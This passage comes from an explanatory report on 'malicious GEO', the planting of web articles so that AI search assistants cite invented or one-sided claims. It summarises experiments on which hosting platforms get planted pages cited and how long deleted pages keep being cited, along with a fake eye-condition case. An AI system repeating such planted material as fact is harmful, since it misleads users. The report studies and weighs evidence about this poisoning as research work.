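The disclosure test catches accurate but one-sided material that fact-checkers miss, but it is hard to apply from outside because articles rarely reveal who paid for them. China's internet regulator has named malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning, though cases are difficult to prove. Lian points out that each article may look harmless by itself, and that an assistant's answer may have changed by the time an investigator checks it.

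### Real rankings and moving targets

On the live web, whether an AI search tool uses a planted page can depend on which site hosts it. Liu and colleagues wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known places. They posted one article from each pair on a platform that AI tools often cite and the other on a platform they rarely or never cite. The frequently cited platform produced the first citation or marker every time. On the other platforms, it took at least 20 posts to get one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citations within a week.

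Doubao cited the invented concept after one day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. When the researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted pages four days later. Unlike a company that controls its own index, someone who deletes a web page has to wait for each search tool to stop using it.

Answers change for other reasons too. NDTV's *Researchers Invented a Fake Eye Condition* reports that chatbots began changing what they said about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström publicised the experiment. A test repeated after the publicity would have given different results even if the fake papers had stayed online. When Tang and colleagues asked an assistant the same question three times, the answers agreed on whether to name the client in only 71% of cases. They also tested ChatGPT using older models from 2024, so their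 figures for it may not match what people see in the current app.

These conditions make it hard to isolate the effect of any one change. Citations rose from 24 to 128 as the number of posts on one platform rose from one to 20, but each post count used a different invented topic. The increase could partly reflect which topics were easier to find or how long the posts had been online. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that text can change an answer once a system has retrieved it, but identifies no technique with a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether systems find a page.

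A stronger live test would randomly choose which of many similar topics receive a planted article, then compare the answers. Researchers could do this with harmless subjects, but false posts about health, finance or politics could hurt people, so Liu and colleagues excluded those subjects from their experiments. For the same reason, the best evidence about planted medical advice comes from simulations, and the evidence about political propaganda comes from observing what others have already published.
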